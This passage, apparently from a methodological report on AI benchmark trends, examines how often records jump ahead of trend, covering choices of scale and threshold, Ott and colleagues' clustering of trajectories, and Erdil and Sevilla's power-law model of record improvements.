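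The jump may partly reflect a difference in training. Graham (2014), in *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks*, enlarged the training set with shifted, rotated and stretched copies of the images. Graham warns that this makes comparison with other papers difficult, because many researchers deliberately limit such copies. On a small set of handwritten Assamese characters, adding copies cut the error of one of Graham's networks from 14.1% to 1.8%. The jump is still progress in a system's performance, but other teams might have made some of that progress earlier if they had trained in the same way.

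On **MNIST**, the size of the jump depends heavily on the year the trend starts. The record error rate fell from 0.56% in 2002 to 0.40% in 2003, but didn't reach 0.35% until 2010. In 2012 Cireşan and colleagues reached 0.23% by averaging the predictions of 35 networks. Their result came 4.6 years ahead of a trend that starts in 2002, or 18.7 years ahead of one that starts in 2003. AI Impacts would classify the second figure as a moderate discontinuity. Either starting year is defensible, because the fast first year might be part of the trend or the end of an earlier period of faster progress.

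The MNIST figure has other weaknesses. The test contains 10,000 digits, so the record went from 35 mistakes to 23. A different sample of digits could easily have changed the new count by about five. The 2006 record had only one fewer mistake than the 2003 record. The EFF's table also omits an error rate of 0.27% that Cireşan and colleagues list among earlier results. If that result dated from the middle of 2011, the 4.6-year jump would become a 2.9-year jump followed by a 1.0-year jump.

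### Choosing a threshold

Across the four benchmarks, 24 records could have been jumps. The number that were depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Jumps among the 24 records | Benchmarks with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 8 (33%) | 4 |
| 2 years | 3 (13%) | 3 |
| 4 years | 2 (8%) | 2 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 |

"Three of four benchmarks jumped" and "no benchmark jumped" are therefore both accurate descriptions of the same data. These figures illustrate the method but don't estimate how often AI performance jumps. All four benchmarks test image classification, their tables mostly cover the same few years, and the same papers appear in several of them. For example, Graham's network set the September 2014 records on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

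Requiring a jump of ten years is a very demanding standard for most benchmarks. For the September 2014 record on CIFAR-100 to be ten years early, measured by log error, it would have had to cut the error from 34.57% to about 8.5% in one step.

A lower threshold finds more jumps but also counts more noise. On a fast-moving benchmark, a half-year jump may reflect only whether a paper was submitted to one conference or the next. Two years seems a reasonable compromise for benchmarks with histories of five to ten years, although the data don't establish it as the correct value. It is best to fix the threshold before looking at the results, and to publish the size of every discontinuity so that readers can apply their own threshold.

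### Choosing a scale

The scale can change a count as much as the threshold does. The next table gives the largest discontinuity on each benchmark under four scales, again with exact dates. One of the scales is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of error rate to success rate.

| | Raw error | Log-odds | Log error | Inverse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.5 years | 4.4 years | 4.8 years | 6.7 years |
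| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| MNIST | 2.1 years | 4.5 years | 4.6 years | 8.4 years |
| All jumps of at least 2 years | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The two extra jumps on the inverse scale are ImageNet's records of 2014 and 2015. They illustrate a general problem with that scale, which makes steady progress look as if it is speeding up. If a benchmark's error rate halves every year, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, the number of images per mistake goes from 2.5 to 5, 10 and 20. Each gain is twice as large as the one before, so each new record is ahead of the average rate so far. On raw error, the same progress gives falls of 20, 10 and 5 points and appears to slow down. On log error all the steps are equal, so it is the natural choice if error rates usually fall by a steady percentage, as they roughly did on ImageNet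 after 2012.

Log error works badly on very hard benchmarks, where scores start close to zero. A model that improves from 1% to 2% correct doubles its score, but its error rate only falls from 99% to 98%, so log error hardly changes. Log-odds is symmetric around 50%, so a step from 1% to 2% correct counts as much as a step from 98% to 99%. Each counts about 18 times as much as a step from 50% to 51%. When error rates are very low, as on MNIST, log-odds and log error give almost the same result.

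Measuring in log-odds also removes the limit on how early a result can come. On the mathematics benchmark in the introduction, the jump from 52% to 79% came 3.5 years early in percentage points and about 4.1 years early in log-odds. A perfect score is at most seven years early in percentage points but infinitely far away in log-odds, and a program cannot calculate with an infinite value. A common remedy is to add half a question to the counts of both right and wrong answers.

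Both log scales assume that zero error is possible, which is often untrue. Cireşan and colleagues put the human error rate on MNIST at about 0.2%, and note that some of the digits their system got wrong were mislabeled. If 0.2% were the lowest possible error, the avoidable error would have fallen from 0.15% to 0.03% in 2012, a cut of four-fifths. On the logarithm of the avoidable error, that result would have come nearly 12 years early instead of 4.6. Nobody knows the true minimum, and the next record, 0.21%, was already very close to 0.2%, so jumps on nearly saturated benchmarks deserve particular caution.

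Random guessing causes a similar problem at the low end of the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses scores about 25%, so a score of 28% is barely better than chance. One solution is to subtract 25 points and divide by 0.75 before converting to log-odds, so that guessing counts as zero.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Some sudden improvements come from how a benchmark scores answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and gives credit only when all of them are right. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in successive years, and the steps are independent, its scores are 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. The last score is almost six years ahead of the trend when measured in percentage points, but on trend in log-odds.

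*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when a hidden score rises smoothly, a test that records only whether the score is above a threshold for success can go straight from 0 to 1. This argument became prominent in a dispute about language models that seemed to acquire abilities abruptly as they grew. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these leaps might be a mirage. Scores such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, jumped sharply, while the probability that the models gave to the correct text improved smoothly.

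Some jumps remain even under continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested saved versions of models from different stages of training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides the percentage of correct answers, they measured the probability each model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which penalises predictions by the square of their error. On all three measures, performance started to improve only when the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

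These studies compare models by size or amount of training, whereas a trajectory compares records by date. Trajectories have the same scoring problem, because a new record often comes from a larger model. A researcher who finds a jump on a benchmark with all-or-nothing scoring should check whether a score with partial credit also jumped. Collections rarely include a partial-credit score, but researchers can sometimes calculate one from the answers Epoch AI stores.

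### The Y-axis problem

No change of scale can correct for questions that are unevenly spread in difficulty. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 100 problems need almost the same level of skill. A series of models that improved by the same amount every year might score 10%, 15%, 75% and 80%, because the third model was the first to reach that level. At the rate of progress between the first two scores, the 75% comes 11 years early in percentage points and 5.1 years early in log-odds. If the problems were spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, the same models might show no jump.

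A researcher could invent a scale on which these four scores, or any rising series, form a straight line, so a count that allowed this would never find a jump. Knowing which scale was right would require an independent measure of the models' ability, which would largely remove the need for the benchmark.

Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that this affects most benchmarks that report the share of tasks completed. Lizka's example is FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its original three levels of difficulty. A new model that scores 20 percentage points higher than the last has solved about 60 more problems. The score doesn't show whether the model is much better at mathematics in general or has learned one skill that all 60 problems required. Lizka concludes that people should use such benchmarks to rank models or track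 milestones, and should not read a sudden rise as a leap in ability.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the problem in terms of measurement. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences always represent equal amounts of the thing measured. Benchmark scores have this property only as measures of performance on the benchmark itself, not of general capability. If one person gets six out of ten questions right on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. Scores can usually show which of two models is more capable, but not by how much.

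Both writers make a partial exception for Elo ratings. A given difference in Elo always corresponds to the same odds of winning, and being good at chess is almost the same as winning games. The lack of large jumps in chess is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than a similar result on a set of questions. Log-odds can be used similarly for a benchmark by treating each question as an opponent. A model that scores 50% then has twice the winning odds of one that scores 33%. But Lewis points out that the odds of beating a particular set of mathematics questions are not the same as mathematical ability.

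Lizka and Lewis disagree about another measure that might seem to have natural units, the time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR estimates this as the length of the longest software tasks a model can usually complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Lizka considers it one of the more trustworthy scales because hours of human work exist outside the benchmark. Lewis replies that if ability rose in proportion to the time horizon, the step from the model Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. This is a persuasive argument against treating hours as equal units of ability, but a sudden rise in the time horizon could still matter because being able to complete much longer tasks has practical consequences.

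Counting jumps is still useful despite the Y-axis problem. Anyone forecasting next year's scores needs to know how often scores depart from their trends, however well or badly those scores measure ability. The problem matters when someone treats a count of jumps in scores as a count of leaps in what AI can do. The most useful check on an individual jump is to look at which questions the new model answered correctly and the old one did not. If those questions cover many subjects and levels of difficulty, a general improvement is more likely than if they are 60 versions of the same problem.

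## Sorting a thousand trajectories by shape

Calculating a discontinuity in years requires choosing a trend, a scale and a threshold, and each choice can change the count. Ott and colleagues used a method that seems to require none of these choices. In the largest study of this kind, they took Papers with Code results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks, covering 947 tasks, and grouped the trajectories by overall shape. About 22% of the trajectories they could group looked like a period of stagnation followed by a burst. This figure is not the share of benchmarks on which AI performance jumped, because a burst in their sense and a jump can each occur without the other.

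### How the grouping works

Ott and colleagues start from three patterns they had seen on individual benchmarks. In continuous growth, the record rises steadily for years. In saturation or stagnation, it rises early and then levels off because technical progress has stopped, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. In the third pattern, the record stays nearly flat and then climbs sharply, which might indicate a late breakthrough.

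To find out how common each pattern was, Ott and colleagues processed the data as follows:

1. They reversed every metric on which lower is better, such as an error rate, so that progress always pointed upwards. Most metrics had a consistent direction, but 87 seemed to run one way on some benchmarks and the other way elsewhere. The team settled those by hand.
2. They kept only trajectories with at least five entries spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the benchmarks they had started with.
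3. They gave each trajectory a value for every day by carrying each record forward until the next one.
4. They rescaled the values so that every trajectory ran from 0 at its first record to 1 at its last.
5. They stretched or compressed each trajectory to the same length, about 1,200 points.
6. They grouped the resulting curves with a self-organizing map.

A self-organizing map is a simple neural network that sorts items by similarity. It starts with a few random curves, called prototypes. The program picks a trajectory, finds the prototype closest to it and moves that prototype slightly towards it. Neighbouring prototypes move too, but less, so that similar ones end up next to each other. Ott and colleagues repeated this 50,000 times. By then, each prototype resembled a typical member of one group, and each trajectory belonged to the group of its nearest prototype.

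| Group | Trajectories | Share | Benchmark that illustrates the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% | UCF101, on recognising human actions in video |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS, on classifying proteins |

Researchers choose the number of prototypes in a self-organizing map before training it, so Ott and colleagues in effect chose to have three groups, the same number as the patterns they had described. A map with six prototypes might have split the burst group in two or moved some of its members elsewhere. The method also assigns every trajectory to a group, so a curve that resembles none of the prototypes still joins the group of the closest one.

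### Bursts without jumps and jumps without bursts

Rescaling lets us compare benchmarks with different metrics, but it removes the size of the improvement. Suppose one benchmark's record rises from 20% to 90%, with most of the gain near the end, and another's rises from 99.0% to 99.5% with the same timing. After rescaling, the two curves are identical. On a test with 1,000 questions, the second "burst" would be only a few more correct answers.

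The method also discards how long each trajectory lasted. A thirteen-month trajectory and a ten-year one both become 1,200 points, so a burst in the converted data might have taken two weeks or half a year. Measuring a discontinuity in years requires that information.

Even a very large jump can be left out of the burst group if it comes in the middle of a trajectory. Suppose a benchmark has yearly records of 50%, 51%, 52%, 72%, 73% and 74%. The record had been rising by one point a year, so the 72% came 19 years early. To illustrate the groups, Ott and colleagues drew three idealised curves: a straight line, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, and one that stays low and then shoots up. They compared trajectories with these curves using Euclidean distance, which is based on the squared gaps between two curves at every point. By that measure, the trajectory with the 19-year jump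 is much closer to the straight line than to the other two curves. Its first half lies below the line and its second half above it, and each of the other curves fits only one of those halves.

The same thing happens with real scores. In the EFF's data, MNIST has a jump of 4.6 years, yet its trajectory is also closest to the straight line. ImageNet, the example of continuous growth, has the largest jump of the four benchmarks in the previous section. The ImageNet history in Papers with Code may cover different years or use a different metric, so this comparison is only suggestive.

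The opposite error is also easy to produce. Suppose the record on a very hard benchmark doubles every year, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. About half of the total gain comes in the last step, so the curve most closely matches the shape that rises sharply at the end. The last record is 3.3 years ahead of the trend in percentage points, but no record is more than about 0.2 years ahead in log-odds. Grouping by shape still depends on the choice of scale, though less visibly, because rescaling the raw scores to run from 0 to 1 keeps equal differences in score equal. Likewise, an error rate that halves every year would look like early saturation.

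For these reasons, the true share of trajectories with a jump could be higher or lower than 22%. The group probably contains many real jumps, since a late jump looks like a long flat period followed by a sharp rise. But it also contains an unknown number of gradual accelerations, negligible gains and apparent bursts caused by missing records, and some trajectories with jumps are in the other two groups.

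The 22% is also a share of trajectories, and that share can be high even when few record results are jumps. The trajectories overlap, since each benchmark appears about 1.6 times on average, under different metrics.

The figure is still useful. A forecaster who saw only the first half of those 241 trajectories and expected scores to keep rising at the same rate would usually have underestimated the later gains, even where progress sped up without any single record standing out. To turn the grouping into a count of jumps, someone could calculate the discontinuity in years for every record in all three groups. Ott and colleagues published the group assignments and the record results, so most of the preparation is done.

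### Each record's share of the total gain

Ott and colleagues also measured individual records. They explain that the ideal way to compare gains on different benchmarks would be to establish a realistic floor and ceiling for each. The score of a trivially simple method could serve as the floor and that of experts as the ceiling. Nobody has such figures for most benchmarks, so Ott and colleagues used the first and last records instead. They define the relative improvement, r, as:

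r = (new record − previous record) ÷ (last record − first record)

An r of 0.4 means that one record accounts for 40% of the progress in the trajectory. In the EFF's figures for MNIST, the error rate fell from 0.56% to 0.21%, a total of 0.35 percentage points, so each fall is divided by 0.35.

| Record | Error rate | Fall in error (points) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.56% | – | – |
| 2003 | 0.40% | 0.16 | 0.46 |
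| 2006 | 0.39% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2010 | 0.35% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 2012 | 0.23% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Last record | 0.21% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The 2003 record has the largest r, but it comes too early in the trajectory to count as a jump under the previous section's rule. The 2012 record, which came 4.6 years early, has a smaller r. The two measures disagree because r compares a gain with the whole trajectory, including later progress.

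Because r depends on the last record, it also changes as a benchmark develops. If the records so far are 40%, 50% and 70%, the 70% result has an r of 0.67. If a later system scores 100%, the r of that 70% result falls to 0.33. Recent records therefore tend to have larger values than older ones, because later gains have had less time to increase the total. The first record can also distort the figures. When the creators of a benchmark publish a weak baseline, the first serious attempt will account for most of the total gain.

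The biggest difficulty is that the r values of a trajectory always sum to 1. A trajectory with three records has only two steps, so at least one must have an r of 0.5 or more, even if neither was unusual. With 21 records, the average r is 0.05. If a fixed total gain were divided at random, the largest step would on average be 75% of the total with two steps, 52% with four and 18% with twenty. Counting every r above 0.5 as a jump would therefore flag nearly every trajectory with three records and very few long ones. The r values should be compared only between trajectories with similar numbers of records.

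The formula also leaves out dates, so a record set after five years of neglect counts the same as an equal gain made five weeks after the previous record.

### Maps of language and vision research

Ott and colleagues used r to draw maps of progress in the two fields. Each row is a task, such as question answering, with related tasks next to each other, and time runs from left to right. A dash marks the first result on a new benchmark, and a diamond marks each later record, with a colour that shows its r. The maps leave out benchmarks with results from fewer than three dates.

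The first language tasks to have many records were information extraction, sentiment analysis, language modelling and question answering, between 2014 and 2016. Gains were modest until 2018, and large gains clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that AI's language abilities may have improved rapidly in those years while the benchmarks still had room for higher scores.

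The way Ott and colleagues built the maps could produce some of this cluster without any change in the size of the typical gain. When a task had several records in one month, the map shows only the one with the largest r. This makes gains look larger in busy months, and 2018 and 2019 were busy because researchers created benchmarks for a wide variety of new language tasks and reported records on many of them. Many recent language benchmarks also saturated quickly, so their trajectories are short and their r values correspondingly large. To check, one could divide the number of large gains in each year by the number of records, using only trajectories of similar length. If the peak remained, it would be good evidence that the period was unusual. The current evidence is weak, and Ott and colleagues themselves describe the clustering as slight.

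The vision map has no comparable peak. Steady work on image classification began in 2013, earlier than on most other tasks, because deep learning first succeeded there. Activity spread to 3D vision in 2016, image generation in 2017, and few-shot learning, in which a system learns from only a handful of examples, in 2018 and 2019. According to Ott and colleagues, the mix of large and small gains has no simple explanation.

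Another pair of maps shows, for each year, how many benchmarks in a task were new, how many had a new record, how many had none and how many had received their final result. From 2019 onwards, many language benchmarks had no new record, and this was not confined to particular kinds of task. A fall in the yearly number of jumps after 2019 could therefore be due simply to fewer records being set, which is another reason to report jumps as a share of records.

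Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is rather unpredictable, with unexpected bursts and periods of stagnation. An earlier version of their study, with 1,688 benchmarks, reached the same conclusion. They attribute this pattern partly to the limitations of benchmarking and partly to real bursts in what AI can do. They describe the transfer of methods between fields as one source of bursts. Researchers applied convolutional networks, which had succeeded on images, to classifying text. Later they applied transformers, the networks behind modern language models, to vision.

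A benchmark can jump when researchers first apply a method that has improved gradually in another field, even though nothing sudden has happened in AI as a whole. A count of jumps can therefore overstate how often the frontier of AI moves suddenly, even if every jump is measured correctly.

Ott and colleagues are cautious about such inferences. They say that their analyses help explain how researchers use benchmarks more than how capabilities have improved, and that hardly anyone has worked out what a given score implies for practical use. They base their claim of unpredictability on how the maps and curves look in hindsight. They did not test it directly by forecasting the rest of each trajectory from its early part and measuring the errors.

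### Which groups of researchers set records

If a few well-equipped organisations produce most of the large gains, jumps on different benchmarks are likely to share a cause, and a forecaster would know where to look for the next one. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) examined who improves on existing records in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*. They took around 2,000 results from 25 popular benchmarks on Papers with Code, or about 80 per benchmark, compared with about seven per dataset in the Intelligence Task Ontology. They grouped researchers and institutions into communities based on more than co-authorship.

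Communities that spanned several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept returning to a benchmark were more likely to improve its record. Ott and colleagues, summarising the study, describe the dominant communities as mostly American or Asian universities working with technology giants such as Google or Facebook. The European Commission's AI Watch reports in *AI research* (2021) that including a technology giant made a community more likely to succeed.

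Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report results on "performance jumps", where their earlier workshop paper, *The Scientometrics of AI Benchmarks* (Barredo, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020), used the term "breakthroughs". AI Watch uses "breakthrough" for outperforming an existing benchmark, even by a small amount. The finding about successful communities is likewise about improving the record by any amount, so it does not establish that these communities are more often far above the trend. Persistence could also explain part of their success, since a community that submits twenty results has more chances to set a record than one that submits only one.

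Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending their results beyond the popular benchmarks they selected. On an obscure benchmark, a single university team may set every record because nobody else is competing. AI Watch adds that very quick progress can indicate overfitting, in which researchers adapt their systems so closely to a benchmark that the gains do not carry over to real use. Overfitting is especially worth checking for when a jump comes from a community that has worked on the same benchmark for years.

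*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a survey of language processing papers, ranks those that claimed a record by their average relative improvement over the previous best. Only two of the top ten came from academia, although most of the papers in the survey were academic. Three of the ten introduced new pretrained models, which are trained on large amounts of general text before being adapted to a task, and none of those three came from academia. This fits the idea that large gains often require a company's resources, but ten papers are too few to establish it.

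The same ranking shows why any measure of a jump should account for elapsed time. On average, the previous bests dated from January 2020 for the top ten papers and from August 2020 for the bottom ten. Older results are usually lower, so they are easier to beat by a wide margin. Some of the difference between the largest and smallest gains may therefore come from seven extra months of ordinary progress, which the formula for discontinuity in years would subtract. The lowest-ranked paper had an average improvement of −18.8%, despite the claim of a record in its abstract. A program that counts jumps should therefore calculate records from scores and dates, not from claims in the papers.

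## Estimating how often a new record is unusually large

Ott and colleagues' measure, r, gives one record's share of a benchmark's total progress, but it doesn't show how often unusually large gains occur. Erdil and Sevilla of Epoch AI come closest to estimating that frequency in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023). They gathered 1,552 record improvements on 435 Papers with Code benchmarks and fitted a statistical model to the benchmarks with enough records. They concluded that gains ten times as large as recent ones happen at most about once in fifty records.

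### Starting with video games

Regularities in how records improve are hard to find in benchmark results, because benchmarks use many different metrics and even the longest trajectory in Erdil and Sevilla's data has only 13 improvements. Erdil and Sevilla therefore began with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible. Speedrunning records are all times, and popular games have dozens of them.

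Sevilla (2021), in *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, had already found that the date predicted the size of the next improvement poorly. The number of records so far predicted it much better, probably because it reflects how much effort players have put into the game. The later model therefore uses the number of records rather than the date.

For the 2023 study, Erdil and Sevilla took the 100 most popular games on the website speedrun.com and kept every category (a game together with a set of rules for completing it) with at least 50 records. That left 25 categories and 1,731 records. On average, the improvements shrank according to a power law, meaning each doubling of the number of records multiplied the typical improvement by the same factor. Over the first fifty records, that factor was about a half. If the tenth improvement took 1% off the record time, the twentieth would typically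 take off about 0.5%.

A few of the 25 speedrun categories also had a trend break, in which slow progress suddenly sped up, but none seemed to have more than one. Erdil and Sevilla tried more complicated models with hidden changes of state, but a simple regression did at least as well. They left trend breaks for later research, so their final model cannot represent a lasting change of pace.

The rarity of trend breaks in speedrunning is weak evidence about AI. Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) report in *On the records* that many technologies improve at constant rates, and that their records are less likely to come in bursts than records in sports and games. The one-in-fifty estimate doesn't depend on speedrunning and AI being alike, because Erdil and Sevilla took the general form of their model from speedrunning but estimated its numbers from AI benchmarks.

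### The benchmark data

Erdil and Sevilla collected results from Papers with Code up to November 2021. They kept only the 318 differently named metrics that measure accuracy, precision or error on a scale from 0% to 100%. This excluded Atari scores, chess ratings and anything else without a fixed maximum.

The 435 benchmarks average 3.6 improvements each. Erdil and Sevilla write that they included benchmarks with eight or more records, but that cannot be true of the final dataset. They may have applied that minimum to each metric across all its benchmarks.

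They fitted the model to the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements. They set aside the last improvement on each for testing, which left 967 improvements for fitting.

### The model

The model first converts each record's error rate to log-odds, the scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The size of a gain is the difference between two successive records on that scale. The model then assumes that

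log(gain) = benchmark's constant + slope × log(number of the improvement) + random noise

The constant allows gains to be larger on some benchmarks than on others. Its average value implies a typical first improvement of 0.21 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 55%.

The slope measures how quickly gains shrink as records accumulate. Erdil and Sevilla estimate it at −0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.69 to −0.46. At that slope, the second improvement on a benchmark is typically 67% as large as the first, the fourth 45% and the tenth 27%.

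The noise covers everything else that makes one gain larger than another. Erdil and Sevilla assume it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and find a standard deviation of about 1. Because the model uses the logarithm of the gain, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the gain by 2.7, and two standard deviations by 7.4. About 95% of gains should therefore fall between a seventh of the typical size and seven times that size, so progress can be very uneven even when nothing exceptional has happened. On a typical benchmark with a first record of 50%, the next record would probably be between 51% and 82%.

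Erdil and Sevilla fit the equation as a random-effects model, which assumes that the benchmarks' constants follow a bell curve. The model estimates the centre and width of that curve from all the data, then pulls each benchmark's constant towards the centre, most strongly where the benchmark has few records. This is a compromise between fitting a separate line to each benchmark, which is unreliable with only three or four gains, and treating all benchmarks as identical, which ignores real differences between them. All benchmarks share one slope because letting it vary in the same way did not improve the results.

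The speedrunning data suggest that this compromise helps most when records are scarce. With only three records per category, the random-effects model predicted later improvements clearly better than separate models for each category did, but with 20 records the two methods were almost equally accurate. The number of records per benchmark is much closer to three than to 20.

### Predicting the last record

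Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by using it to predict the final improvement on each of the 254 benchmarks. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts no improvement and with a version in which gains shrink exponentially, by a fixed percentage with every record. Their main measure, the mean L2 error, penalises large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Forecast | Mean L2 error |
|---|---|
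| No improvement | 24.0% |
| Gains shrink exponentially | 17.3% |
| Gains shrink by a power law | 16.9% |

The power-law model's advantage over the baseline is far too large to be due to chance, but the baseline is very weak. It forecasts no improvement, which is always wrong because the test includes only improvements. A forecast that each gain would equal the average of earlier gains would have been a harder test. Erdil and Sevilla compared their speedrunning model with moving averages of past gains, but found the benchmark trajectories too short for a good comparison of that kind.

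The test also doesn't establish how gains shrink. The power-law and exponential versions had almost the same error, and Erdil and Sevilla consider the data inadequate to choose between them. The choice has little effect on the estimated frequency of large gains, which depends mainly on the amount of noise, but it greatly affects their conclusion about saturation.

### Where "one in fifty" comes from

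Erdil and Sevilla derive their estimate from an example in which the first improvement on a benchmark is 1 unit of log-odds. They round the slope to −0.5, so after about 55 improvements the typical gain has shrunk to 0.135. Another gain of 1 unit would then be 7.4 times the typical size, or two standard deviations above it. Under a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 2%.

They describe this as the frequency of gains an order of magnitude larger than recent ones, but 7.4 is somewhat less than ten. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a factor of ten is 2.3 standard deviations, which gives a probability of 1.1%. The fitted value is closer to 1.08, which raises the probability to 1.6%. Tenfold gains should therefore make up between 1% and 2% of records, and "at most one in fifty" is a fair summary.

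The example also goes far beyond the data, since no benchmark had more than 13 improvements. After 13 improvements with the fitted slope, the typical gain is still 23% of the first, and another gain as large as the first would have a 7% to 9% probability. On the benchmarks Erdil and Sevilla studied, a late gain as large as an early one was not especially rare.

If one record in fifty were such a gain, the dataset's 1,552 improvements would include about 31. With an exact factor of ten, the number falls to between 17 and 25. These are model estimates, because Erdil and Sevilla do not list the individual gains. Even 31 large gains, each on a different benchmark, would affect only 7% of the 435 benchmarks.

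A tenfold gain is easy to notice. On a typical benchmark with a record of 80%, the fifth improvement would raise the score to about 81.3%. A gain ten times as large in log-odds would raise it to about 90.3%.

The calculation compares large gains with the typical gain that the model predicts at that point, although Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, which summarises the study, compares them with "recent improvements". A gain ten times the previous one is much more common than one ten times the typical gain, because the previous gain may itself have been unusually small.

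| Size of the new gain | Probability if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 | Probability if it is 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7.4 times the typical gain | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| At least 10 times the typical gain | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| At least 10 times the previous gain | 5.2% | 6.5% |

The figures in the last row would be slightly lower if the estimate accounted for the tendency of gains to shrink. Even if the model is exactly right, testing the estimate by dividing each gain by the one before should still produce roughly one tenfold increase in twenty records.

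### Large gains and years of progress

The model doesn't use dates, so a gain that is large under the model isn't necessarily a discontinuity when measured in years of progress. For example, a gain ten times the usual yearly one can be exactly on trend if it comes after ten years without a record.

The opposite happened on the image-recognition benchmarks in the EFF's data. Three records came at least two years early when measured by log error, but none was a tenfold gain.

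| Record | Discontinuity | Gain in log-odds | Compared with the average earlier gain on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2012 (AlexNet) | 4.8 years | 0.57 | 4.6 times |
| CIFAR-100, 2014 | 2.3 years | 0.50 | 5.3 times |
| MNIST, 2012 | 4.6 years | 0.42 | 2.7 times |

Under the model, AlexNet looks less exceptional than its reputation suggests. The typical second improvement on a benchmark is 0.14 in log-odds, about a quarter of AlexNet's gain. Allowing for the noise and the differences between benchmarks, about one in eight of these improvements should be at least as large as AlexNet's.

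The one-in-fifty estimate cannot be combined with AI Impacts' finding that 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities. AI Impacts counted only jumps that represented at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, while many tenfold gains on benchmarks would represent only a few years.

Forecasting also requires converting the frequency per record into a frequency per year. If one in fifty records is a large gain, a benchmark with one new record a year should have a large gain about every fifty years, and a benchmark with seven should have one about every seven years. Someone who follows 50 benchmarks with one record a year each should expect to see about one large gain a year.

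### How reliable the estimate is

Erdil and Sevilla checked the normal distribution against the model's errors. About 2% of the errors were off by a factor of at least 7.4, roughly as they expected. The fitted standard deviation of 1.08 implies slightly more, about 3%, so very large gains may be a little rarer than a normal distribution predicts. This is possibly because records often improve by tiny amounts, which would increase the estimated noise in both directions even if few gains were unusually large.

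This check supports the estimate for gains of about seven times the typical size, although 2% of 967 improvements is only 19 cases. It gives much less support to claims about more extreme gains. The probability of a gain 100 times the typical size is about one in 100,000 if the standard deviation is 1.08, and about one in 500,000 if it is 1. A collection of 1,552 improvements is too small to show whether either figure is right. If the true distribution had a heavier tail than the bell curve, enormous gains could be hundreds of times more common than the model implies without changing the result of the 2% check.

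The 1,552 improvements are also not fully independent, because one advance can set several records. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) built a daily index of AI progress from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets. One of the increases they highlight included improvements on 43 combinations at once. If the 31 large gains in Erdil and Sevilla's data came from only ten advances, one in fifty could still be the right average, but it would be much less certain. Large gains would then tend to come several at a time, followed by long periods without any.

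Large jumps may be rarer in overall AI progress than on single benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that large discontinuous jumps are rare in fields where people are already working hard to improve performance. Part of the argument concerns problems made up of several smaller ones. If an AI system needs to solve all of them, the unsolved ones still limit it after a breakthrough on one. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, total progress is a sum of many partly independent contributions, whose ups and downs tend to cancel out. This reasoning is persuasive when the contributions are largely independent, but weaker for general-purpose models, because one new training method can improve many abilities at once.

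### Newer evidence

Nobody appears to have fitted Erdil and Sevilla's model to newer benchmark results or published another estimate of how often gains are ten times their usual size. But several later studies are relevant to the model's assumptions.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studies when records occur. Its data include 10,439 algorithms across 385 AI tasks from Papers with Code, as well as superconductors, data science competitions and Formula 1 racing. In all these fields, records came in bursts separated by long gaps. The more attempts people had made since the last record, the more attempts they were likely to need for the next.

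If records arrive in bursts, large gains would cluster too, even if every record had the same 2% chance of being one, because busy periods contain more records. Bursts also make the number of records in a given year hard to predict, which adds uncertainty to any conversion from records to years.

Yin and Wang explain the bursts by distinguishing radical innovations, which start over with a new solution, from incremental ones, which improve one part of the best existing solution. After each incremental success, researchers turn to another part, where improvement may be easier. If this is right, a large gain might often be followed by a series of small ones. Erdil and Sevilla's model would not capture that pattern, because its noise is independent from one record to the next. But Yin and Wang analysed the timing of records, not the size of gains, so their results cannot show whether the pattern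 exists.

Both studies reject the idea that progress resembles repeated random draws from a fixed distribution. If it did, each record would be harder to beat than the last, and the number of attempts between records would grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. Erdil and Sevilla found that the time between records stayed constant or grew slowly. Yin and Wang found that records accumulated faster than random draws would produce them.

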